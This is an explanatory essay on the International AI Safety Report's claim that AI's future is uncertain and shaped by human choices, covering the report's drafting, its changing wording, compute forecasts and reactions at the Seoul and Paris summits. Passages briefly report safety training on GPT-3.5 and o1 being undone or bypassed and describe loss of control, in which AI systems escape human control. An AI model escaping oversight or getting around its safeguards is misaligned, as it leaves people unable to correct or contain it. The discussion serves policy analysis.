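# The International AI Safety Report's claim that AI's future is uncertain and depends on human choices

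## The report's origin and its first statement of the claim, 2023 to May 2024

The International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and supported by about 30 governments, says that the future of general-purpose AI is uncertain and could turn out very well or very badly. It adds that the decisions of societies and governments will determine that future, so nothing about it is inevitable.

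The International AI Safety Report makes two claims about the future of general-purpose AI, which is AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The uncertainty claim is that a wide range of outcomes, from very good to very bad, is possible. The choice claim is that decisions by societies and governments determine which outcome occurs. A person can accept the uncertainty claim and still reject the choice claim, since some unpredictable events, such as earthquakes, are outside any government's control. Bengio and his colleagues first made both claims in an interim report in May 2024, reworded them in the first full report of January 2025, and published a second edition in February 2026.

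### The commission at Bletchley Park

The report was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments. Several people proposed an AI counterpart in the autumn of 2023. In September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts along IPCC lines (ANSA, 2023). On 26 October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, took up the idea in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He argued that countries had no shared understanding of the risks and could not work together without one. He wanted the countries attending his coming summit to nominate an expert panel to publish a "State of AI Science" report. A day later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and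 colleagues, 2023) set out a design for a similar body, also based on the IPCC. The group behind it included Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

Countries attending the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 agreed to support the report. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, announced the agreement and named Bengio, a Turing Award winner, as chair. He closed by quoting Stephen Hawking's remark that AI would probably be "the best or worst thing to happen to humanity", and added that if the collaboration lasted, "we can make it the best". Sunak was expressing a politician's hope, six months before the experts delivered their review, but his remarks already contained both parts of the report's later claim, that AI's future is uncertain and that it depends on human choices. This does not show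 that the scientists took their conclusion from him.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the mandate to synthesizing existing research on "frontier AI", the summit's term for the most capable models of the day. The report was meant to give the 29 countries at the summit and the European Union a shared understanding of the risks. It was to inform policy without making policy or regulatory recommendations.

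### Who wrote it, and under what rules

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim report, had 75 contributing experts. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the 32 who sat on the Expert Advisory Panel. Another 26 were senior advisers, mostly academics, and a small writing group under Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center drafted the report. The chair excluded company representatives from this first round to avoid conflicts of interest.

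The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the report's principles and procedures in February 2024, gave the panel an advisory role and gave Bengio, the chair, the final say on scope, choice of writers and wording. Panel members who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views printed in the report. Bengio wrote in the foreword that the British government had agreed to complete independence for the scientists. A disclaimer states that the text does not represent the views of any government that supported it, so the phrase "backed by 30 governments" can mislead.

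By contrast, representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, in a process that typically takes five to seven years, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from a workshop of the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. Bengio's team had about six months. No government had to agree to the sentence about the decisions of governments, so it carries the authority of the experts and their chair and shouldn't be read as something that 30 states have accepted. The paper also mentions the accusation that the search for political compromise has made the IPCC's predictions too optimistic.

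The AI report's ban on recommendations follows the example of the IPCC, whose governing principles require reports that are "neutral with respect to policy". The British rules for the AI report use nearly the same words. Pouget and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that an assessment that prescribes solutions risks its scientific credibility and gets caught up in international politics. Governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on a description of the problem. The interim report's introduction therefore leaves policymakers to balance opportunities against risks.

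### What "general-purpose AI" covers

The report's subject changed from frontier AI to general-purpose AI between the mandate and the interim report. Bengio and the writing group counted a model (the mathematical core of an application) as general-purpose if it can perform a wide variety of tasks, or if developers can adapt it to do so. A system, which is a usable product containing one or more models, is general-purpose if it is based on such a model or on a specialised model derived from one. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app is a system. A model that handles many tasks within a single field, such as structural biology, also counts as general-purpose.

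The report further limited its scope to AI at least as capable as the leading models of early 2024, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3. It left out autonomous weapons and narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones. It also distinguished general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at almost all cognitive tasks. The claim therefore concerns a technology already in wide use as well as its possible successors, and does not depend on anyone building a machine with human-level abilities.

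### The wording of May 2024

The claim appears three times in the interim report, in versions of different strength. All three include the statement that nothing about the future is inevitable.

| Place in the text | The uncertainty claim | The choice claim |
|---|---|---|
| Key points at the head of the executive summary | "a wide range of trajectories appearing possible even in the near future" | "the decisions of societies and governments that will determine the future of AI" |
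| Conclusion of the executive summary | The same words | "much will depend on how societies and governments act" |
| Conclusion of the whole report | "remarkably uncertain", with very positive and very negative outcomes possible "as well as anything in between" | Many questions "depend on the choices that societies and governments make" |

"Determine" is considerably stronger than "much will depend". The longer passages are also more specific about what is open to choice: who develops AI and how, which problems they build it to solve, how much of the possible economic gain societies obtain, who benefits, and what kinds of risk people take on. The executive summary adds how much to invest in research on reducing the risks. These choices mostly concern the direction of AI and the distribution of its effects. Few people dispute that governments can influence who benefits from a technology. It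 is harder to say whether they can prevent the worst outcomes, and the list does not separate the two questions.

The final conclusion is more careful about the worst outcomes than the key points are. In it, Bengio and the other writers state that whether further risks emerge depends on four things: the rate of progress in capabilities, the technical methods that developers and regulators use, the decisions of governments and societies, and the success of global coordination. Only the third is explicitly about decisions, though methods and coordination are arguably matters of decision too. The rate of progress is at best partly a matter of decision, since it depends on what research happens to discover as well as on regulation and money.

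The uncertainty claim rests mainly on disagreement among experts. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The report projected that, if trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with 40 to 100 times the computing power of the largest published in 2023, though shortages of data, chips, capital or electricity could hinder this. Experts also disagreed about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, but they broadly agreed that the systems of 2024 lacked the capabilities for it. "A wide range appears possible" therefore doesn't give a probability for any outcome; it means that the experts could not rule the scenarios out and did not agree on how likely they were.

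The interim report offers less support for the claim that AI's future depends on human choices. It does not discuss policy interventions or how regulation might affect the speed of development, so it has no evidence on how well government decisions have worked. It does connect this claim to the one about uncertainty, by observing that differing views about the risks often come from differing expectations about what society will do to limit them and how effective those steps will be. On that account, some of the uncertainty about AI is about what people will do, and forecasters who agree on every technical fact can still predict different futures because they expect different safeguards.

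The sentence names societies and governments as the ones whose decisions count. Yet Bengio's closing note calls companies the main driver of recent advances, and the chapter on capabilities attributes the growth in computing power mostly to industry labs' willingness to devote data centre resources to large training runs. This is evidence that human choices matter, but the choices are those of a few firms. Governments also differ in how much influence they have. Okolo, a member of the writing group, observes in *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems* (2024) that countries outside the West and China, particularly in the Global South, will have less agency over further advances and gain less from them. The interim wording does not mention that societies and governments are very unequal in this respect.

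### The appeal to the precautionary principle

In the conclusion, Bengio and the writers argue that because general-purpose AI will probably have profound effects and progress might stay rapid, "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus". They say the principle also implies a need to spend money and effort on studying and reducing the risks.

The precautionary principle is a rule for acting before the science is settled. Its standard statement is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states should not postpone cost-effective measures merely because scientific certainty is incomplete. The uncertainty claim alone could equally support waiting for better evidence. But loss of control would be about as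 irreversible as damage can be, so under the precautionary principle, uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to delay.

This is a mild use of the principle, though. It normally justifies measures against the harm itself, such as limits on a pollutant, but here it justifies discussion and research, which few people would oppose. The principle also covers only cost-effective measures, and the interim report has no estimate of any measure's cost. The use is probably mild because the report was barred from making recommendations, though an "urgent need" comes close to being one. That phrase is also hard to square with the introduction, which leaves policymakers alone to judge "the appropriate level of prudence and caution". John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York and one of the senior advisers, treated the principle as optional when the report came out, calling the review particularly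 relevant to "those wishing to apply" it.

### Ireland's dissent

Only one panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, used the right to have a differing view printed. Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". Seoighe acknowledged that the text describes the future of AI as not predetermined, but thought its language could make readers believe that humanity faces a bleak future "no matter what steps are taken". This could weaken the report's effect on policymakers, in Seoighe's view.

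Seoighe did not dispute that AI's future is uncertain or that it depends on human choices, but objected that the tone of the rest of the report undermines the second claim. The objection matters because that claim is meant to tell governments that their actions make a difference. A minister who finishes the report believing that disaster will come anyway has taken away the opposite message, whatever the conclusion states, and has no reason to act.

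The report's contents give the objection some force. Bengio and the writers set out to cover risks and technical ways of reducing them, without a full assessment of benefits. Chapter after chapter describes a danger, and the chapter on remedies reports that no existing technique gives quantitative guarantees of safety. The claim about choice rests on laws and institutions, but the report leaves these out because its mandate excluded recommendations and the writers chose to omit policy interventions altogether. It therefore lists many problems with only partial technical fixes, then tells readers that the outcome depends on human choices. In a second note, Seoighe asked for future editions to fill this gap by covering the range of regulatory approaches that could reduce societal risks, and assessments of the effect on human rights before developers build and deploy AI systems. This request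 did not conflict with the mandate, because a report can describe what regulation can do without recommending any. The conclusion does, however, open with the benefits, including those in medicine, education and research, and the other 31 panel members recorded no objection to the tone.

### Presentation before the Seoul summit

Britain released the interim report on 17 May 2024, days before the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's accompanying press release, *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), presented the report as showing what AI could do if governments and society "fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". It softened the claim about choice by saying that future decisions would have "an enormous impact", not that they would determine the outcome. Some contributors stressed the uncertainty, including Ziv Katzir, Israel's panel member, who quoted the baseball player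 Yogi Berra on the difficulty of predicting the future. Yi Zeng, the member from China, praised the report but saw a limit to what choice can achieve, answering "No" to his own question of whether people would be able to prevent all the risks.

Writing personally, Bengio went further than the report could. His website post, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), urged readers to use "our collective agency" to shape AI's path as soon as possible, because nobody knows when human-level AI might arrive. The Canadian Press story, which the radio station CJME carried, led with the experts' disagreement and the uncertainty over whether AI would help or harm, and left out the claim that AI's future depends on human choices.

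Governments responded politely to the interim report at the AI Seoul Summit but were noncommittal. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU declared that they intended to use assessments like this one to guide and align their policies, "where appropriate". A day later, in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU representative noted the report's publication and looked forward to the final version, due before the next summit in France. China had a member on the panel but is not among the 27. Neither statement repeats the claim that government decisions will determine the future of AI, although the ministers did plan one such decision. They would work with companies and researchers to identify the level at which a frontier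 model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

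## The January 2025 wording and the argument behind it

The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, 2025), came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It kept both claims from May 2024 but reworded the second. The last key finding now opens with the sentence "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future". The report had 96 contributors, up from 75. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had reviewed the text, although the chair had kept companies out of the first round. According to the British government's web page for the report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), neither industry nor governments influenced the content.

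### What changed from the interim report

| Place in the text | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Last key finding, main statement | "nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" | "AI does not happen to us: choices made by people determine its future" |
| Last key finding, on decisions | They "will determine the future of AI" | They "determine which path we will take" |
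| Conclusion of the executive summary | "much will depend on how societies and governments act" | The same words |
| Final conclusion, on choice | "Nothing about the future of AI is inevitable" | The new sentence from the key findings |
| Final conclusion, on urgency | "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" | "an urgent need to work towards international agreement" |

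Bengio and his co-writers said three times in the interim report that nothing is inevitable. In the 2025 report, that statement appears only in the conclusion of the executive summary. A stronger claim, "Choices determine its future," replaces it elsewhere. The earlier statement denies only that the outcome is fixed in advance, so it would be true even if everything depended on luck. The newer one needs more evidence because it names a cause.

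The warning about fatalism is also new. Bengio and colleagues write that uncertainty "can evoke fatalism" and make AI look like something that happens to people. Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, similarly worried that readers of the interim report might think the future bleak whatever anyone did. The passage cites no study showing that uncertainty causes fatalism, and the link is not obvious, since people who are sure of a disaster seem more likely to give up than people who are unsure.

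The final conclusion no longer appeals to the precautionary principle. Bengio and colleagues now base the urgency on AI's probable profound effects on many aspects of life and the possibility that progress will stay rapid. They don't explain this change in the conclusion. They also replaced "consensus", which scientists could reach among themselves, with "international agreement", which normally requires governments. The new wording is closer to a policy recommendation, which the report's mandate doesn't allow.

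### One claim at several strengths

The 2025 text claims that people don't know how AI will develop, and that different decisions by societies and governments would lead to a different outcome. It words the claim about uncertainty in much the same way throughout, but the claim about choice varies in strength, from "much will depend on" in the executive summary to "determine" in the key findings.

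The wording also varies on who makes the choices. The headline refers to "people", and the sentences below it refer to "societies and governments". Hardly anyone could deny the headline, since people build, sell and use AI. It would be true even if the engineers and managers of a few companies made all the choices. The claim about governments is harder to establish because it requires that governments can steer those companies.

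"Determine" is also hard to reconcile with the final conclusion, where Bengio and colleagues repeat the interim report's list of what decides whether further risks emerge. The list includes the rate of progress and technical methods as well as government decisions. According to the key findings, major advances may require research breakthroughs, "which are hard to predict". A government can fund the search for a reliable way of controlling AI systems but can't guarantee that it will succeed, so "much will depend on" fits the list better.

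### The evidence for uncertainty

Most of the evidence for the uncertainty claim concerned the speed of progress. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues thought that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years, and that expert opinion and the available evidence supported each possibility. The main dispute was over scaling, which means training models with ever more computing power and data. Those who expected scaling to keep working pointed to "scaling laws", observed relationships between training resources and a model's average performance that had held across million-fold to billion-fold increases in computing power. Sceptics answered that existing systems partly relied on memorising their training data and lacked common sense and an understanding of the physical world, so further progress might need new ideas.

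Experiments at the time did not settle the matter, because they gave evidence to both optimists and sceptics. In one set, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human oversight) did better than expert engineers on AI research tasks when both had two hours or less, but the humans did better with eight hours or more. Experts also disagreed about loss of control within the next several years. Some considered it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

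The uncertainty claim is about good and bad outcomes, but this evidence is largely about the speed of progress, and fast progress could go well or badly. Bengio and colleagues connect the two by observing that what AI can do is a key contributor to many of its risks. They call AI's benefits vast but leave them outside the report's scope, so for the "very positive" half of the range, the report lists hopes in medicine, education and research without reviewing the evidence for them.

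The most specific forecast was that, if recent trends continued, developers would train some models by the end of 2026 with roughly 100 times the computing power used to train the largest models of 2023, and by 2030 with 10,000 times. The interim report had given a range of 40 to 100 times for 2026. Computing power for the leading models had been growing about fourfold a year, which compounds to a factor of 100 after about 3.3 years and 10,000 after about 6.6.

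The shortages listed in the interim report could still stop this growth. The largest training runs of 2030 would need between one and five gigawatts of power, and by then developers might have used up the human-written text on the internet. Bengio and colleagues thought the growth more likely to become infeasible after 2030, but they still considered it likely to be feasible until then, "depending on investment and policy decisions" by companies and governments.

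### The note on o3 and what happened to the forecast

The report's cutoff for new evidence was 5 December 2024. Between then and publication, OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them at the front of the report. The model had done much better than any earlier one on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio wrote that on one test of abstract reasoning, it achieved what many experts, "including myself, thought was out of reach until recently". He took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but cautioned that nobody outside OpenAI had information about the model's real-world abilities.

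The note supports the uncertainty claim because the report's chair had not foreseen a result that arrived within weeks of the deadline. It also counts against treating slow and fast progress as equally likely, since progress was faster than expected. Part of the improvement came from giving a trained model more computing power to work on each problem, known as "inference scaling", which a forecast of training runs alone does not capture.

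Two years later, the training runs with public figures are well below the forecast. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the original GPT-4 of 2023 among the models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, and a hundred times that is more than 10²⁷. As of September 2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of, for Grok 4, had taken about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. His statement doesn't rule out larger runs, and companies usually keep these figures secret, so someone may have come closer to the forecast than the public figures show.

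A lack of hardware doesn't seem to be the explanation. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft data centre could do about 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4's training took. Developers chose to use their chips differently. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the last, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern. OpenAI instead trained it with less computing power than GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, applying OpenAI's newer training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much computing power for experiments.

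Capabilities advanced quickly anyway, contrary to the slow progress that some experts still expected in January 2025, and McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms. The forecast was wrong about computing power partly because of research discoveries and partly because of companies' decisions. Bengio's note had also called for a better understanding of how developers' growing use of AI might affect the speed of its development. METR, an independent evaluator, has since studied this at one company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

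### The evidence for choice

The main support for the claim that AI's future depends on human choices is a list of methods that companies can use, and regulators can require, to reduce the risks. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, train it on inputs designed to make it misbehave, and monitor it once it is in use. Bengio and colleagues find that several layers of monitoring and intervention, combined with human oversight, improve safety.

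But the report also finds serious limits in nearly all of these methods and concludes that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". In one experiment, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, by training it further on only ten examples of harmful text. Users found ways around the safety training of a later model, o1, within days of its release. Tests before release are spot checks that often miss hazards, and computer scientists could not guarantee that a system would never behave in a particular way. A government's decision to require such methods may change little if the methods work poorly.

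Governments also have to make these decisions with less information than companies have, and competition can discourage both from using the methods. Some decisions can't be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies, so one company's choice can take options away from every government. International agreement is difficult because states would want to check that others were complying. Special features in AI chips might one day allow such checks, but Bengio and colleagues found no reliable mechanism of that kind.

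Rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute may also be less effective than they seemed. The 2025 report warned that the uncertain pace of algorithmic progress mattered for such policies. According to IT之家, McCandlish now argues that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵.

The 2025 report's largest omission concerns regulation. Like the interim report, it expressly leaves out how different approaches to regulation might affect the speed of AI development. Its summary and conclusion also don't estimate how much any policy would reduce the chance of a bad outcome. They establish that governments have options, but choices "determine" the outcome only if those options also make a large difference.

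### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" about when to act, in which policymakers must often weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances before much scientific evidence exists. If they act early, their measures might turn out to be unnecessary or ineffective. If they wait for stronger evidence, a risk might arrive before society is ready, or it might be too late to do anything about it. Bengio and colleagues illustrate how fast this can happen with cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of AI making it easy.

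The International AI Safety Report describes two approaches that may ease the dilemma. In the first, companies or governments agree in advance on measures that take effect when new evidence of a risk appears. This avoids some unnecessary measures, but it works only if the evidence appears early enough, and a jump in capabilities like o3's could leave little time to act. The second approach requires developers to provide evidence that a model is safe before they release it, though that evidence is only as reliable as the available tests.

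When evidence is uncertain, the evidence dilemma covers the downsides of acting too early as well as too late, without ranking them, whereas the precautionary principle covers only the downsides of delay. This arguably suits a report that isn't allowed to recommend policies. The dilemma also qualifies the claim that AI's future depends on human choices, because a measure that would work this year may be useless in three years. Waiting is also a decision, so governments can't avoid the dilemma by putting off a choice.

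### Why uncertainty does not imply influence

The key finding moves directly from saying that the future is uncertain to saying that decisions can shape it, as if the first claim supported the second. An invented example shows why it doesn't. In the example, slow and fast progress are equally likely, and under weak policy the chance of a bad outcome is 0.2 if progress is slow and 0.8 if it is fast. The overall chance under weak policy is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is as uncertain as a coin toss. It is 0.5 whether strong policy would work or have no effect, so the uncertainty doesn't show that the choice of policy matters.

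| Policy | Bad outcome if progress is slow | Bad outcome if progress is fast | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy, in either world | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Strong policy where it has no effect | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Strong policy where it works | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.175 |

Forecasters who assume that policy will be weak give the same answer, 0.5, in both worlds, so a government can't use their uncertainty to work out which world it is in. To find out, it needs evidence about what happens under strong policy, such as the record of similar rules in other industries or tests of whether a required safeguard works.

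"Determine" is too strong even in the world where policy works. Strong policy cuts the chance of a bad outcome by about two thirds, but that chance is still six times as high under fast progress as under slow. Like the 2025 report, the example leaves out any effect of policy on the speed of progress. If strong policy also raised the chance of slow progress from 0.5 to 0.8, the overall chance of a bad outcome would fall further, from 0.175 to 0.1.

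Disagreement between experts can be a sign of influence only when they disagree because they expect different policies. In the world where policy works, a forecaster who expects weak policy will answer 0.5 and one who expects strong policy will answer 0.175, even if they agree about everything else. Bengio and the interim report had pointed to this kind of disagreement, but the January 2025 key findings no longer mention it. They attribute the disagreement to different interpretations of the existing evidence, which experts can have whether or not they think policy works.

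## How governments, the press and critics responded in 2025

The British government and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, announced the 2025 report on the same day and in nearly the same words, but they differed on who makes the choices. According to the UK government's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*, outcomes "depend on the choices made by policymakers". Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) kept the report's own, broader phrase, "societies and governments". Both announcements used "depend on", the weaker of the report's two wordings.

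Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* went further, taking the conclusion to mean that all of AI's possible effects are, in the reporter's words, "a primarily political question". The executive summary of the *International AI Safety Report* makes a weaker claim, that the speed of progress is "not a purely technical question" and may depend partly on regulation. Still, the reporter's reading fits the items on the conclusion's list that politics normally settles, such as who benefits from AI, better than it fits research breakthroughs.

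Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish panel member who had objected to the interim report's tone, was more positive about the full edition. In an interview for Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025), he said that in later drafts the team in Britain had dealt with Irish objections about human rights. He used the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AI today to aviation at the time of the Wright brothers, when "it is still time to regulate". The comparison assumes that regulators will have about as much time with AI as they had with aviation, but Seoighe also said that nobody knows how quickly the risks will arrive.

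### The Paris summit

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Bengio presented the report at the École normale supérieure, a Paris university, as scientists gathered for the summit, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. The organisers gave the report only a side event while company executives took the main stage, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet recalled banners in the main hall reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction".

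Both articles argue for stronger AI governance, so their disappointment is unsurprising. But an attendee who seems to have liked the summit more gave a similar account in a summary posted online by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, calling the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who sat on a panel with Bengio, thanked him for the report but called it "very, very long" and said she had not finished it, according to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*. The Chinese translation ran to more than 400 pages.

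Fifty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's closing statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories commend the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul and recommit themselves to starting a scientific panel on AI through the UN (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). They do not mention the International AI Safety Report, but they treat AI's direction as something governments can influence, for instance by preventing market concentration and helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. They do not discuss the very bad outcomes that the report considers possible. When Transformer leaked the draft statement, Russell, one of the report's senior advisers, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

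In his lecture slides *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, the New Zealand computer scientist Alistair Knott suggested half-jokingly that the report was itself to blame. He praised its science but thought it had missed chances to give governments concrete advice, for example on laws requiring companies to be transparent. The report's mandate ruled out such advice, but Knott, like Seoighe in 2024, also wanted it to cover regulation in general more fully.

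The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement. The Law Gazette noted that the American government gave no reasons for its refusal. US vice president JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The Spectator's *Read*, which also printed the speech, led with his line that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

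Vance's speech, which is often contrasted with the report, also treated government decisions as important in shaping AI. He said that America's lead was "no accident" and credited an open regulatory environment. The mistake he wanted to avoid was acting too early, which is one half of the report's evidence dilemma. He disagreed with the report about the range of possible outcomes. He said that AI "will never replace human beings", while the report's experts were less certain even about much milder forecasts.

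Britain objected for nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), gave the same two reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords.

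Bengio wrote on X that the science showed major risks, near enough that leaders needed to take them "much more seriously", and that "the summit missed this opportunity". Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) contrasted his post with the mood at the summit, where Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the biggest risk might be "missing out". Countries now had the shared account of the risks that Rishi Sunak had asked for in 2023. Such an account may be necessary for cooperation, but it was clearly not sufficient, since the two governments most involved in AI safety at Bletchley Park would not sign a mild statement with the rest.

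### The argument that the future is already written

Eight months after the Paris summit, three founders of the company Mechanize denied that people can steer AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have fixed the course of civilisation "to a first approximation". This is technological determinism, the view that human decisions can do little to change how technology develops. The essay does not mention the International AI Safety Report.

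Tamay Besiroglu, however, had been in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report* as a researcher at Epoch AI. He co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 and later left for Mechanize, according to Fortune. He has not contradicted himself, because the report states in a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing group.

Barnett and colleagues begin by observing that inventions depend on earlier ones and so become possible in a certain order. Once an invention is possible, somebody soon makes it. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. The computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, by the essay's estimate, and OpenAI trained the model two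 years later. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When the Spanish reached Mexico in 1519, they found irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

Barnett and colleagues argue that people can hold back a technology if a substitute works about as well. Countries could limit nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the nineteenth century, and American controls on encryption software collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Since AI could in principle do any task, a country that gave it up would fall far behind, so they conclude that AI that fully replaces human workers is inevitable. They also think it is desirable and that people should speed it up.

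Simultaneous invention shows that no single inventor is indispensable, but it is weak evidence about governments acting together, because nobody was trying to stop Hall or Héroult. A list of such inventions also leaves out any technology that everyone left alone. The nuclear example is mixed too. International efforts did not prevent the technology, but eighty years after the first bomb only nine states had nuclear weapons, and South Africa had built some and then dismantled them.

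Barnett and colleagues call human cloning a genuine counterexample. They answer that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so a single generation of restraint proves little. Luke Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that this answer makes the theory impossible to refute, because any technology that people successfully restrain then counts as one that wasn't decisive. The objection is a good one unless determinists can say in advance which technologies are decisive. They have done so for AI, which at least makes that prediction testable.

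Drago also gives examples of societies steering technology. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Donors founded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return, which brought forward an industry that was not yet profitable. These cases show that people can change the order in which technologies arrive, which Drago calls "differential technological development". But all of them except the wheel involve speeding a technology up, and it is harder to hold back one that rivals want. Renewable energy also fits the Mechanize theory fairly well, because it is a substitute for fossil fuels. In a different reply, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that humanity coordinates poorly now but can get better at it, and that a better coordinated civilisation could choose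 its path.

Mechanize stands to profit from the future its founders call inevitable, and the essay ends by saying the company is hiring software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". This commercial interest is a reason to check the argument closely, but it doesn't refute it. Drago may have a commercial interest too, since he has his own startup.

Barnett and colleagues concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and their essay opens with a choice between hastening the technology and waiting for others. This is consistent with the report's claim about choice, which doesn't require that humanity could do without AI. A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if researchers used it to find better ways of controlling AI systems. Even if the essay is right that machines will eventually do all the work, people can still choose how well they prepare for it.

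### Competition between countries and companies

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, defends a more limited determinism. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2025 that technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". In his view, groups can ignore a new technology or use it as they please until one of them gains an advantage from it. The others then have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. On this account, rivalry is the main obstacle to choice, so people's freedom depends on how intense it is and whether they can do anything about it.

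An invented example with two countries shows how rivalry can keep both from making a choice they would like to make. Each country either develops AI carefully or races. In each pair of numbers, the first is how good the result is for country A and the second is how good it is for country B.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. A does better by racing in both cases, so it races, and B reasons the same way. Both end up with 2, though each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Telling the two governments that their choices determine the future would not help, because neither is ignorant or fatalistic and each is already making its best choice.

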